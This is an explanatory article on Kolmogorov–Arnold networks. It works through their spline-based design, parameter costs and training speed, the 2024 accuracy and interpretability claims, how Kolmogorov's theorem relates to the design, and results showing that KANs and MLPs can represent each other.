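# Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and the claim that they are interpretable by construction

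## What is a Kolmogorov–Arnold network and what was claimed for it?

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, is a neural network in which each connection applies its own learned function of one variable and each node only adds its inputs. In an ordinary neural network, each connection instead multiplies its input by a single learned number. Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed the design in April 2024 in *KAN*, which the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) published in 2025. The network is named after Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, whose 1957 theorem states that addition and functions of one variable are enough to build any continuous function of several variables.

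Kolmogorov–Arnold networks are attractive because anyone can plot a function of one variable. If a network contains nothing else, a scientist might look at it after training, recognise a sine or a logarithm, and write down the law behind the data. Ordinary networks fit data well but do not let scientists do this.

### From the ordinary network to the KAN layer

The ordinary neural network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), consists of layers of nodes, each holding a number. To compute each number in the next layer, the network multiplies every number in the current layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts the weights and constants but not the nonlinear function.

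A KAN has neither the weights nor the fixed function at the nodes. Liu and colleagues define its layer by one equation:

x_{l+1,j} = Σ_i φ_{l,j,i}(x_{l,i})

Here x_{l,i} is the value at node i of layer l, and φ_{l,j,i} is the edge function, the learned curve on the connection from that node to node j of the next layer. The curve on each connection transforms the value passing through it, and the receiving node adds the results. Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* that an MLP mixes its inputs before applying a nonlinear function, whereas a KAN applies its functions before mixing.

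A KAN's shape is the list of its layer sizes. A KAN of shape [2,5,1] has two inputs, five nodes in the middle and one output, so it has 2×5 + 5×1 = 15 edge functions.

### What an edge function consists of

A computer needs some way to store a curve and adjust it. Liu and colleagues use the form

φ(x) = w_b·silu(x) + w_s·Σ_m c_m B_m(x)

The silu term is a fixed curve, x/(1+e^(−x)), which is near zero for large negative inputs and near x for large positive ones. The coefficients c_m start as small random numbers, so an untrained edge function is close to a scaled silu. The function departs from that shape only as training changes the c_m.

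The sum on the right is a B-spline, a smooth curve built as a weighted sum of polynomial bumps B_m, each non-zero only on a short interval. The set of bumps depends on the grid size G, which is the number of intervals that divide the input range, and the spline order k, which is the degree of the polynomial pieces and is usually 3. There are G+k bumps because some that begin outside the range extend into it. The bumps are fixed, and training sets their weights.

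With G=5 and k=3 on the range from −1 to 1, the grid points lie at −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and eight bumps cover the range. Only three bumps are nonzero at any grid point, so the height of the spline there is one sixth of one coefficient plus two thirds of the next plus one sixth of the one after. Each bump is four intervals wide, so changing one coefficient moves the curve over at most four intervals, which is most of the curve on a grid of five intervals but only a small part of it on a grid of a hundred.

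The bumps run out beyond the grid. In this example the last one reaches zero at 2.2, and for larger inputs the edge returns only its silu term. This matters because a hidden node holds a sum of curves, whose range shifts as training reshapes them, so the grid has to change too. The ICLR version of *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which values between −3 and 3 reach an edge whose grid covers −1 to 1, and the program stretches the grid to −3, −1.8, −0.6, 0.6, 1.8 and 3. Liu and colleagues had first tried rescaling the values to fit a fixed grid, which performed worse. A curve carries information only where data have passed through it, so interpreting one means checking its range as well as its shape.

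### Multiplying 3 by 2

KAN nodes can only add, so even multiplication has to be built from other operations. Liu and colleagues build it by hand from the identity xy = (x+y)²/4 − (x−y)²/4, which needs only sums and squares and fits a network of shape [2,2,1]. With x=3 and y=2, the six edges do the following, where t is the edge's input.

| Connection | Edge function | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
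| x to hidden node A | t | 3 | 3 |
| y to hidden node A | t | 2 | 2 |
| x to hidden node B | t | 3 | 3 |
| y to hidden node B | −t | 2 | −2 |
| A to output | t²/4 | 5 | 6.25 |
| B to output | −t²/4 | 1 | −0.25 |

Node A holds 3+2 = 5, node B holds 3−2 = 1, and the output node holds 6.25−0.25 = 6. Cubic splines can reproduce straight lines and parabolas exactly, so with w_b set to zero this network multiplies without error as long as every value stays within its grid. A grid from −1 to 1 on the last two edges would fail here because A's value of 5 is outside it.

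Liu and colleagues also trained a KAN on products rather than building it by hand. They started with shape [2,5,1], removed the idle nodes, and again ended with [2,2,1]. But the trained network used a different identity, 2xy = (x+y)² − (x²+y²). For 3 and 2, its hidden nodes correspond to 5 and 13, and half of 25−13 is again 6. The two networks have the same shape and compute the same function, yet the edge from x to the second hidden node is a straight line in one and a parabola in the other. Multiplication can be decomposed in more than one way, so the curves show only how a particular network computes it.

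### The price in parameters

An MLP with L layers of width N has about N²L weights. A KAN of the same shape has as many edges, but each edge stores G+k coefficients, so it has about N²L(G+k) in total. At G=5 and k=3, each edge has eight coefficients, or ten parameters including w_b and w_s, where the MLP has one weight. The small multiplier above stores 48 coefficients. Between two layers of 100 nodes, a KAN has 80,000 coefficients, compared with 10,000 weights in an MLP.

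Liu and colleagues reply that KANs usually need a much smaller width N. The parameter count grows with the square of the width, so a KAN one third as wide as an MLP has one ninth as many edges. With eight coefficients per edge, it has slightly fewer parameters than the MLP. Whether a KAN is smaller in practice therefore depends on whether it can perform the task at that width.

### The claims of 2024

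The paper made five claims for KANs, with the MLP as the point of comparison.

Liu and colleagues claimed that smaller KANs can reach "comparable or better accuracy than larger MLPs" when fitting functions. Their most striking result came from solving a Poisson equation, a standard equation in physics, on a square. A two-layer KAN of width 10 reached a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁷ with roughly a hundred parameters, while a four-layer MLP of width 100 reached 10⁻⁵ with roughly ten thousand. They noted that the true solution was a simple formula, which may have made the comparison unfair to the MLP. On a set of equations from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks, they found that the two kinds of network performed about equally well.

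Liu and colleagues also claimed "faster neural scaling laws", meaning that the error shrinks more quickly as the network grows. In their theory, the error falls as (number of parameters)^(−α), where α is k+1 for splines of degree k, however many inputs the function has. For cubic splines α is 4, so doubling the number of parameters would cut the error to a sixteenth. The theorem assumes that the target function can be built from smooth edge functions. In the 2025 text, they call this a strong assumption and warn against expecting the law to hold across machine learning.

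Another claim was that KANs can avoid catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of MLPs to lose what they learned on one task when they train on a second. A KAN's splines are built from local bumps, so new data should change only the nearby coefficients. Liu and colleagues tested this on a one-variable curve with five peaks, presenting the peaks one at a time. The KAN kept the earlier peaks, while the MLP lost them. The researchers described the example as extremely simple and left open what "local" would mean with many inputs.

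"KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks" also claimed that the networks are interpretable because they "can be intuitively visualized and can easily interact with human users". The accompanying software draws every curve on its connection and fades the weak ones. A user can then prune idle nodes and replace a curve that looks like a sine with an exact sine function.

The last claim was that KANs can serve as "collaborators" that help scientists "(re)discover" laws, with one example from knot theory and one from the physics of electrons in disordered materials. When the authors used KANs to search the knot data for relations without specifying which variable to predict, they found three, all already known, and the paper says "we have not discovered anything new yet".

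### The authors' own limits, and the reception

In the abstract, Liu and colleagues claim an advantage over MLPs only on "small-scale AI + Science tasks". They also call slow training the biggest bottleneck, since KANs usually took about ten times as long to train as MLPs with the same number of parameters. KANs are slower because they have to evaluate a different function on every edge, while an MLP applies the same function at every node, which graphics chips do very efficiently. Liu and colleagues regarded the slow training as an engineering problem that they had not tried hard to solve.

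The timings in the 2025 version support the figure and show where the slowdown is worse. In image reproduction, the KAN took ten to sixteen times as long as a plain MLP with a similar number of parameters. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a KAN with G=5 took 436 seconds and an MLP of the same shape took 8, so the KAN took more than fifty times as long. It reached 98.2% accuracy, against 97.9% for the MLP. Optimised software has since narrowed the gap, but two years after the first paper, Hoever and Schiele (2026), in *KANLib*, still named heavy computing requirements and inconsistent software as obstacles to research on KANs.

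KANs still drew enthusiasm, and Liu wrote of "unwarranted attention, which is way beyond my expectation" on the software's PyPI page, *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs)*. People most often asked Liu whether KANs would become the next generation of large language models, although Liu had written the code for small examples in mathematics and physics. Liu answered that KANs were probably not yet a simple plug-in for machine learning, and that KANs and MLPs could not replace each other.

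By May 2026, Noorizadegan and colleagues had listed nine earlier surveys of the field and more than fifty public code collections, many of them for variants that use other kinds of curve. In their table of published comparisons, KANs tend to do better on accuracy and worse on speed. But they caution that careful attempts at fair comparison often contradict one another, and that the advantage over a well-designed MLP depends strongly on the problem.

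The 2024 version of "KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks" argued for accuracy first and interpretability second. The ICLR version reverses the order, recommends KANs "especially when interpretability is desired", and calls interpretability the original motivation.

### What "interpretable by construction" means

A model is interpretable by construction if its own parts are meant to be readable without a separate explanation method. Most methods for explaining neural networks are instead applied after training. Two popular ones, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a given prediction, but these estimates can be wrong about how the model works.

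Liu and colleagues placed their work within mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs. They wrote that most researchers in the field study existing networks, while a minority design networks or training methods that should be easier to understand. They placed KANs with the minority, as work in which "the model and training method are by design interpretable". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of the field, classifies KANs the same way and adds that nobody has yet convincingly shown them to work at the scale of large language models.

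*Are Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs) Suitable for Imbalanced Data Classification?* (2025) includes an example, a KAN that predicts where a protein sits in a yeast cell. Its curve for one measurement rises through the middle of the range and then levels off, and a biologist can compare that pattern directly with what is known about the protein. In an MLP, the effect of the same measurement is spread over all the weights.

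The argument is sound for a model in which one curve connects each input directly to the output, but it is weaker for a model with hidden nodes. In the multiplication network, the functions on the two edges leaving x are both straight lines, and nothing in either line alone indicates that the network multiplies.

### Three things the word can mean

Part of the disagreement over KANs comes from the word "interpretable", which can refer to three different abilities.

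The design of a KAN lets a person see each of its curves, whatever the network's size. But this can be of little use. Alves (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, reconstructed all 884,736 edge functions in the KAN layers of a language model with about ten million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Viewing them all at one per second, without a break, would take about ten days.

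A person may be able to put the curves together and state the whole function, as a formula or in words, but good curves do not guarantee this. One example is the rule for adding velocities in special relativity, (u+v)/(1+uv), with speeds given as fractions of the speed of light. Liu and colleagues needed five layers to build it by hand, but pruning a trained KAN left only two. They could explain the difference in hindsight because physicists know that the inverse hyperbolic tangent turns this rule into plain addition. Someone without that knowledge could look at every curve in such a network and still fail to write down the rule. Liu and colleagues concede that compact networks can make interpretability "subtle" in this way.

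Or a person may be able to predict what the network will do on new inputs and change its behaviour on purpose. This can be difficult even when every curve is visible. The multiplication network is as transparent as a network can be, but if someone bends the curve from node A to the output upwards by 0.5 around the value 5, the network gives 6.5 for 3 times 2 and 4.5 for 4 times 1. A small edit to the curve has changed the output by about the same amount for a whole strip of inputs, namely all pairs of numbers that add up to roughly 5. A person can work this out in advance for six edges, but with hundreds of thousands of edges in several layers, seeing a curve gives little idea of what bending it will do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes the related point that readable parts, whether researchers extract them after training or design them in, are units of analysis, and that an explanation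 also has to cover how they act on one another.

Which ability matters depends on the use. A physicist with a table of measurements wants the function written as a formula, and may never need to alter the network. A language model with billions of parameters probably has no short formula, and the practical need is to predict and correct its behaviour. Liu made the same distinction on the software page, writing that interpretability "can mean wildly different things for LLM and for science", and gave this as a reason not to apply the paper's conclusions to language models.

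## Does the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem justify the design?

The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem is about continuous functions of n variables, each running from 0 to 1. Any such function f equals

f(x_1, …, x_n) = Σ_{q=1}^{2n+1} Φ_q( Σ_{p=1}^{n} φ_{q,p}(x_p) )

where every Φ_q and φ_{q,p} is a continuous function of one variable. The inner functions φ_{q,p} act on the inputs, and the outer functions Φ_q act on the sums. The formula is a two-layer KAN of shape [n,2n+1,1]. With two inputs it has ten inner functions, five outer ones and the shape [2,5,1], from which Liu and colleagues started when they trained a network to multiply.

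The equality is exact, and the number of functions depends only on n, however complicated f is. For a given n, the same inner functions work for every continuous f, and only the outer functions change. Noorizadegan and colleagues recount two later simplifications. George Lorentz showed in 1962 that a single outer function is enough, so that function contains everything specific to f. David Sprecher showed in 1965 that shifted and rescaled copies of one function can replace all the inner ones.

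### Hilbert's thirteenth problem

The theorem came out of a question unrelated to computing, the thirteenth in a list of open problems that the mathematician David Hilbert presented in 1900. It concerned the general equation of degree seven, whose solutions depend on its coefficients. Hilbert conjectured that continuous functions of two variables were not enough to express this dependence. The conjecture implies that some continuous functions of three variables cannot be built from continuous functions of two (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026, *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*). Arnold refuted this in 1957 with a nine-term formula that expresses any continuous function of three variables using only functions of two. Later that year Kolmogorov showed that functions of one variable and addition are enough.

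Hilbert had asked only whether such parts exist. Nothing in the problem required anyone to be able to compute them or recognise them.

### Why the functions are rough

The idea behind the proofs is to pack the n coordinates of a point into one number, which the outer function uses to look up the value of f. *The Kolmogorov–Arnold representation theorem revisited* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2021) gives a simple version that drops the requirement of continuity. For example, suppose x = 0.27 and y = 0.84 in decimal. Putting a zero after each digit of x gives 0.2070. Doing the same to y and shifting the result one place to the right gives 0.0804. The sum is 0.2874, in which the digits of x and y alternate. Applying one function to each coordinate and adding the results therefore stores both numbers without loss.

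Both stages of this scheme can introduce jumps, even when f is very smooth. As x rises to 0.3, its spread-out form jumps from about 0.209 to 0.3. The addresses 0.2999… and 0.3000 are neighbours, but they belong to points at opposite edges of the square, one with y near 1 and the other with y = 0. If f is simply y, the outer function therefore has to jump from 1 to 0 at that address.

Kolmogorov needed continuous functions, so the jumps had to become steep slopes. Kůrková (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, describes the inner function as a staircase in which smaller steps repeatedly replace each step until the graph is a fractal that rises everywhere. The packing fails for points on a slope, so the formula has 2n+1 terms, each using a staircase with its slopes in different places. Each of a point's n coordinates can fall on a slope in at most one staircase, so at any given point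 at least n+1 of the 2n+1 staircases, a majority, work.

Kolmogorov's inner functions are increasing, so they have a slope almost everywhere and cannot be nowhere differentiable, as Noorizadegan and colleagues call them. In most known constructions that slope is zero almost everywhere, according to *Explicit Construction of Approximate Kolmogorov Superpositions with C2-Smoothness* (Song, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). B. L. Fridman showed in 1967 that inner functions of limited steepness are enough, but no version has inner functions whose slope varies continuously, because such functions cannot keep the addresses distinct.

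### What smooth parts cannot represent

Anatoli Vitushkin had already found in 1954 that the answer to Hilbert's question depends on smoothness. *PDE constraints on smooth hierarchical functions computed by neural networks* (2020) notes that a sum of nine terms of the form g(f(x,y),z) can represent any continuous function of three variables if f and g only have to be continuous. If f and g must also have continuous derivatives, some continuously differentiable functions cannot be represented this way.

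Samadi, Müller and Schuppert (2024), in *Smooth Kolmogorov Arnold networks enabling structural knowledge representation*, apply Vitushkin's general condition to KANs. Suppose the target function has n variables and k continuous derivatives, and the functions that make up the network have n′ variables and k′ continuous derivatives. If k′/n′ is greater than k/n, finite networks cannot represent every target exactly. In a KAN, n′ is 1 and cubic splines have two continuous derivatives, so k′/n′ is 2. For targets with three variables and three continuous derivatives, k/n is 1. Some of these targets therefore have no exact representation as a finite KAN, even if each edge can carry any curve with two continuous derivatives.

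Extra layers do not remove this obstacle, because the condition covers finite networks of any depth. Samadi and colleagues also give a counting argument for a network of fixed size. A function of three variables has (p+1)(p+2)/2 different derivatives of order p at a point, and for a general smooth function these can take any values. A network with m one-variable functions has at most (p+1)m + m(3+m) numbers to produce them. With ten functions and p = 30, the network has 440 numbers for 496 derivatives. A larger network also falls short at a high enough order, because the number of derivatives grows with the square of p, while the network's count grows in proportion to p.

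All this concerns exact representation. A network can still approximate a function that it cannot represent exactly, and the main dispute about the theorem was about this difference.

### Irrelevant or relevant?

Robert Hecht-Nielsen suggested in 1987 that the theorem could serve as a foundation for neural networks, with a fixed inner layer and learned outer functions. Girosi and Poggio disagreed in their 1989 paper, *Representation Properties of Networks: Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Irrelevant*.

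Their argument assumes that a useful network consists of simple smooth units with a finite list of numbers for training to adjust. Kůrková restates it with two explicit premises. First, the inner functions are highly non-smooth, so the usual units cannot compute them, and Vitushkin's result rules out smooth substitutes. Second, the outer functions depend on f and have no parameterised form, meaning that no formula with a finite list of adjustable numbers covers them all, so training would have nothing definite to adjust. Neither layer of the formula could then be a layer of a trainable network, so the formula would be no guide to building one.

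Both premises are true of the exact theorem, but the conclusion follows only if the network has to equal f exactly, and Kůrková rejected that requirement. Mathematicians usually construct very rough functions as limits of smooth ones. At each stage of Kolmogorov's construction, the functions must take prescribed values on finitely many intervals, but between those intervals they can do almost anything within bounds. Sums of sigmoids, the S-shaped functions then standard in neural networks, can approximate such functions as closely as needed. The same holds for the outer function, which now has finitely many parameters that depend on f. Kůrková proved that for any continuous f and any tolerance, some finite network of this kind approximates f to within that tolerance everywhere.

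The reply answers both objections, but its construction needs many units. Kůrková estimates that the two hidden layers need nm(m+1) and m²(m+1)^n units, where m grows as the tolerance shrinks. With m = 10, the second layer has 12,100 units for two inputs and about 1.46 million for four. Schmidt-Hieber calculates that the construction uses more than m^(4+n) weights, while standard methods need only about m^n for the same accuracy. A deep ReLU network built on a modified version of the theorem, with most of its layers approximating the inner function, can match the standard methods but does no better. The m^n figure still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

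Kůrková's network is also an ordinary MLP, since its units are sigmoids and its connections carry weights. Kůrková acknowledged that other researchers had already proved that an MLP with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function. The reason to use Kolmogorov's theorem anyway was that a direct construction shows how many units are needed. The reply makes the theorem relevant to neural networks in general, but it gives no reason to put learned curves on the connections.

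### Kolmogorov networks before 2024

Researchers had been building networks based on the theorem for decades before Liu and colleagues did. Noorizadegan and colleagues divide these networks by whether they keep the universal inner functions.

Sprecher published algorithms for computing the theorem's inner and outer functions in 1996 and 1997. Mario Köppen found and corrected a flaw in the algorithm for the inner functions in 2002, and Jürgen Braun and Michael Griebel gave a rigorous proof in 2009. With the inner functions fixed, only the outer function has to be fitted to data, which Lai and Shen do with linear splines.

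Boris Igelnik and Neel Parikh's Kolmogorov Spline Network of 2003 learned both the inner and the outer functions as cubic splines, which makes it a close predecessor of the two-layer KAN. ExSpliNet, a later spline network, also learned its inner functions instead of using universal ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this earlier work and describe their contribution as extending it to arbitrary width and depth and using modern training methods.

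In 2003, Igelnik and Parikh asserted that their network with N terms approximates functions with a bounded gradient to an error of order 1/N, while the derivatives of all its splines stay below a limit that does not depend on N. Song and colleagues show that this limit cannot exist. The inner functions have to rise from one step to the next across gaps about 1/N² wide, so their derivatives grow with powers of N.

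Song and colleagues replace the construction with one that does have a proof. Its inner and outer functions all have two continuous derivatives, and for functions of limited steepness the error is again of order 1/N. But the inner functions are still shaped like staircases, and they bend more sharply as N grows. A grid with N intervals along each axis has about N^n boxes, and the outer functions have to store values of f box by box. For four inputs and N = 10, that is about ten thousand boxes per outer function.

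### The answer of 2024

Liu and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had come to regard the theorem as "theoretically sound but practically useless" for machine learning, but they gave two reasons for more optimism. First, a network can have more KAN layers and need not keep the two-layer form with 2n+1 middle nodes. Second, most functions in science and daily life are smooth and have a sparse compositional structure, meaning they consist of a few simple steps that each involve a few variables. They compared this attitude to that of physicists, who care more about typical cases than about the worst case.

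Liu and colleagues give the example of the function exp(sin(x₁²+x₂²) + sin(x₃²+x₄²)). A KAN of shape [4,2,1,1] computes it in three layers. The first squares the inputs and adds them in pairs, the second takes the sine of each sum and adds the results, and the third applies the exponential. Four of the network's eleven edges are zero, and each of the other seven applies a square, a sine or an exponential. The theorem's shape for four inputs, [4,9,1], has 45 edges, and Liu and colleagues write that this shape may not have a smooth solution for the function.

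An experiment supports this point. Wang, a co-author of the paper, reports in the thesis *Singularity Formation* (2026) training KANs with two and three layers on a rescaled version of the function. The two-layer network learned highly oscillatory curves. The three-layer network, which can represent the function smoothly, reached a lower error with a smaller gap between training and test data. This is good evidence that depth can turn unreadable curves into readable ones, but only for a single function, which the researchers chose because they knew its structure.

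For other functions, the network's structure has to suit that of the target. Samadi and colleagues tested this with decision-tree models in place of KANs. One model received x₁ and x₂, another received y₁ and y₂, and a third combined their outputs. This arrangement learned x₁²x₂ + y₁y₂². It failed on x₁y₁y₂ + x₁x₂y₂, which is equally short and smooth, because its terms mix variables from the two groups.

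A KAN has more freedom, since every input connects to every node of the first layer. The formula the tree models failed on equals x₁y₂(x₂+y₁), and for positive inputs a KAN of shape [4,2,1,1] can represent it with smooth functions. One hidden node adds x₂ and y₁, and the other adds the logarithms of x₁ and y₂. The next layer adds the logarithm of the first node to the second, and the last layer exponentiates the result. Whether most scientific functions have such smooth solutions and whether training finds them are empirical questions, and the theorem has no bearing on either.

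### What theory there is for deep KANs

In 2024 Liu and colleagues wrote that they knew of no generalised version of the theorem for deeper KANs. Noorizadegan and colleagues describe the design of KANs as "inspired—rather than dictated" by the theorem, and they list large differences between the two.

| | The theorem | A KAN |
|---|---|---|
| Inner functions | Fixed, the same for every f | Learned from data |
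| Smoothness | Continuous, but never fully smooth | Smooth splines |
| Shape | [n,2n+1,1] | Any width and depth |
| Where f enters | Only in the outer functions | In every layer |
| Result | Exact equality | Approximation |

Liu and colleagues' error bound applies only to target functions built from smooth edge functions. Ismailov (2026) points out in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for universality of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks* that the bound is not a universal approximation theorem, which would have to show that KANs can come arbitrarily close to every continuous function.

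Ismailov then proves such a theorem for the edge functions that Liu and colleagues use. It holds even if the spline degree and grid are fixed in advance, as long as the network can be as deep and wide as necessary. The proof needs only straight lines and one fixed curve σ on the edges. If σ is not a polynomial, the KAN can copy an MLP. The first layer uses straight lines to form the weighted sums, the second applies σ to them, and the last uses straight lines to apply the output weights. If σ is a polynomial, differences between shifted copies of it give the square function. Squares can be combined to give products, as in the multiplication networks of Liu and colleagues. Products and sums then give all polynomials, which can approximate any continuous function.

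This proof uses neither Kolmogorov's theorem nor learned curves. Ismailov shows that if σ is not a polynomial, a KAN is universal even when each edge can only be σ or one of five straight lines (0, 1, t, −t and t/2). The proof does not establish how large the network must be for a given accuracy. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe the approximation theory of KANs as in its early stages, and write that KANs have yet to be rigorously compared with ordinary networks in accuracy and number of parameters.

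The theorem gives even less support to the claim that a KAN's parts are readable. In Kolmogorov's formula, the inner functions are the same for every continuous f, so studying them reveals nothing about f. All the information about f is in the outer functions, which act as scrambled lookup tables in the constructions above. KANs depart from the theorem by learning their inner functions, so they can avoid this problem, but learning does not ensure readability either. By Ismailov's construction, every MLP with one hidden layer is also a KAN, with a straight line or a copy of σ on each edge. Each edge is easy to plot, but the network is still as hard to understand as the MLP.

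## How does it differ from an ordinary network with learned activations?

Liu and colleagues write that KANs have "no linear weights at all", but writing out the edge functions brings a weight matrix back. Leaving the silu term aside, each edge function is a weighted sum of fixed bumps, so node j receives

Σ_i φ_{j,i}(x_i) = Σ_i Σ_m c_{j,i,m} B_m(x_i)

Training changes only the coefficients c. The layer therefore expands each input x_i into G+k fixed features B_m(x_i), then multiplies all the features by an ordinary weight matrix. The silu term adds one more feature per input.

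### A layer with six weights

An example is a layer with two inputs, one output and three bumps per input. The bumps are triangles, the simplest kind (splines of degree 1), with peaks of height 1 at −1, 0 and 1, and each falls to zero at the neighbouring peaks. For inputs x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.25, the layer computes its output as follows.

| Feature | Value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| B₁(x₁) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
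| B₂(x₁) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B₃(x₁) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B₁(x₂) | 0.25 | −1 | −0.25 |
| B₂(x₂) | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| B₃(x₂) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.25. Plotted as a KAN, the first three weights give the V-shaped curve |x₁| and the last three give the straight line x₂, and |0.5| − 0.25 is also 0.25. The program stores one row of six weights, which a person can view as two curves.

The example also shows that the curves are not unique. The three triangles add up to 1 everywhere on the grid, so adding 0.1 to the first three weights and subtracting 0.1 from the last three raises one curve by 0.1, lowers the other by 0.1 and leaves the output unchanged. Wang, Siegel and colleagues (2025) point out this ambiguity in *On the Expressiveness and Spectral Bias of KANs*. A reader can therefore interpret the shape of such a curve but not its height.

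A deep KAN repeatedly computes nonlinear features from each node's value and multiplies them by a matrix. An MLP does the same, but it computes one feature per node, while a KAN computes G+k. *Leveraging KANs for Expedient Training of Multichannel MLPs* (Actor, Southworth and colleagues, 2025) describes a spline KAN as an MLP with several channels per node, each with its own fixed shift.

### Building the bumps from ReLUs

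The shifts come from a second rewriting, which expresses each bump using shifted ReLUs. The triangle with its peak at 0 equals ReLU(x+1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x−1). A cubic bump on an evenly spaced grid is a weighted sum of five shifted ReLUs, each cubed, with weights in the proportions 1, −4, 6, −4, 1.

Suppose a KAN has layers of ten nodes, with G=5 and k=3, and all edges leaving a node share one grid. An MLP can reproduce it by making eight copies of each node's value, shifting each by a different grid point and applying the cubed ReLU. This gives 80 units per layer and 6,400 connections between layers. But the eight copies of a node have the same incoming weights, so only 800 weights can be set independently, as many as the KAN has coefficients. An unrestricted MLP with 80 units per layer can form 80 different weighted sums, while this one forms only ten and shifts each one eight ways.

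This is the precise version of a criticism that spread soon after the first paper. *Kolmogorov Arnold Network*, a note on a personal website, describes a KAN as "an MLP, with some repeats and shift before ReLU", and links to a Reddit discussion titled "Kolmogorov-Arnold Network is just an MLP". Liu and colleagues had conceded much of the point, writing that KANs are "nothing more than combinations of splines and MLPs".

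### The theorems in both directions

Wang and colleagues prove that MLPs and KANs can represent each other exactly on a bounded region. Their MLPs use the activation max(0,x)^k, which is the ordinary ReLU when k=1, and their KANs use splines of degree k.

| | MLP to KAN | KAN to MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | Width W, depth L | Width W, depth L, grid size G |
| Width of the copy | W | (G+2k+1)W² |
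| Depth of the copy | At most 2L | At most 2L |
| Grid size of the copy | 2 | None |
| Parameters of the original | Order W²L | Order GW²L |
| Parameters of the copy | Order W²L | Order G²W⁴L |

Wang and colleagues turn an MLP into a KAN by replacing each MLP layer with two KAN layers, one whose edge functions are straight lines and one that applies the activation, much as in Ismailov's proof. Two grid intervals are enough because the activation has only one breakpoint, at zero. *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks* (Schoots, Villani and uit de Bos, 2025) avoids this doubling of depth for KANs with piecewise-linear edges by placing the weight and the ReLU on the same edge.

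The reverse direction requires w_b = 0 on every edge, because no finite combination of powers of ReLU equals the silu curve, so it does not exactly cover the standard KAN. The construction gives each of the W² edges in a layer its own set of G+2k+1 units, one for each point of the extended grid. For W=10, G=5 and k=3, that is 1,200 units per layer. A full matrix between two such layers has 1.44 million entries, compared with the KAN's 800 coefficients.

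The abstract describes this increase as a factor of the grid size, but the counts in the body of the paper give a factor of order GW². Wang and colleagues take the gap as a sign that KANs with fine grids may represent certain functions more efficiently. The theorem is limited evidence for this because it gives the size of only one construction. Wang and colleagues show that the width cannot be smaller if every edge has its own grid and the MLP uses one hidden layer for each KAN layer, but they do not know whether a deeper MLP could be smaller.

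Much of the increase also comes from how the count treats zeros, repeats and separate grids. With shared grids, the copy in the earlier example needed 80 units per layer instead of 1,200. Schoots and colleagues find no increase in non-zero parameters when they convert a piecewise-linear KAN, though the resulting network is very wide. Their count holds if the network keeps each node's plain sum as a separate step. An ordinary MLP has no such step, so it has to repeat the weights.

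The asymmetry also does not determine which network is smaller on a real task. An MLP trained on data may match a KAN's accuracy without reproducing each of its curves.

### Learned activations at the nodes

KANs differ from MLPs in two ways. Their activation functions are learned, and these functions sit on the connections instead of the nodes. Liu and colleagues tried to separate the two changes with learnable activation networks (LANs), which keep an MLP's weight matrices but learn a spline at each node.

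LANs have far fewer parameters than KANs of the same size. A LAN of width N and depth L has N²L + NLG parameters, so at N=100 and G=5 each layer has 10,000 weights and only 500 spline parameters, while a KAN layer has 80,000 coefficients. In a test on image reproduction, Liu and colleagues let the sine activations of an existing design change during training. This improved the image and increased the number of parameters by about 4%.

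They found LANs less accurate and much harder to read than KANs, but more accurate than MLPs. The LANs' curves did not reveal the small formulas for which they call KANs "perfectly interpretable". They suspected that the weight matrices left too much freedom, and concluded that removing the matrices seems necessary for interpretability. They call these results preliminary, and their evidence on readability consists of plots for a few toy functions.

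A KAN has weight matrices too, so the feature rewriting suggests a narrower explanation. In a KAN's first layer, every weight belongs to a single input, so you can plot each group of weights as a curve against a named variable such as temperature. A LAN applies its curves to mixtures of all the inputs, so reading a curve also requires reading the weights that define the mixture. This advantage shrinks with depth, because from the second layer on, a KAN's curves also act on sums of many terms.

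### PowerMLP

If an MLP can represent the same functions, it may be possible to keep a KAN's accuracy without its slow splines. Qiu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *PowerMLP*, propose a network whose layers, except for the last, have the form

Ψ(x) = α·silu(x) + σ_k(ωx + γ)

Here σ_k is the k-th power of ReLU, α and ω are weight matrices, and γ is a list of constants. The last layer only multiplies by a matrix and adds constants. PowerMLP is an MLP that uses powers of ReLU as activations and has an extra silu path. This path supplies the term missing from the theorem of Wang and colleagues. Qiu and colleagues prove that PowerMLPs and KANs represent the same functions on any bounded region, if both can be as large as needed.

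The PowerMLP paper attributes the slowness of KANs to the standard recursive formula for B-splines, which builds each bump from bumps of lower degree. By the paper's formulas, a KAN layer with k=3 and G=3 needs about 200 arithmetic operations per connection, compared with about four for PowerMLP and two for an MLP. In eight tasks on the same graphics card, PowerMLP trained about 40 times faster than the KAN, with ratios from 24 to 95. On a set of photographed house numbers, training took 90 seconds for the KAN, 2.4 for PowerMLP and 1.5 for the MLP. PowerMLP also had the lowest error on most of the paper's function-fitting tests.

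The speed comparison used Liu's own software, so part of the gap is due to that software rather than to KANs themselves. *Multilevel Training for Kolmogorov Arnold Networks* (Southworth, Actor and colleagues, 2026) uses the ReLU rewriting to compute the splines directly, which is faster than the recursion and still gives a KAN.

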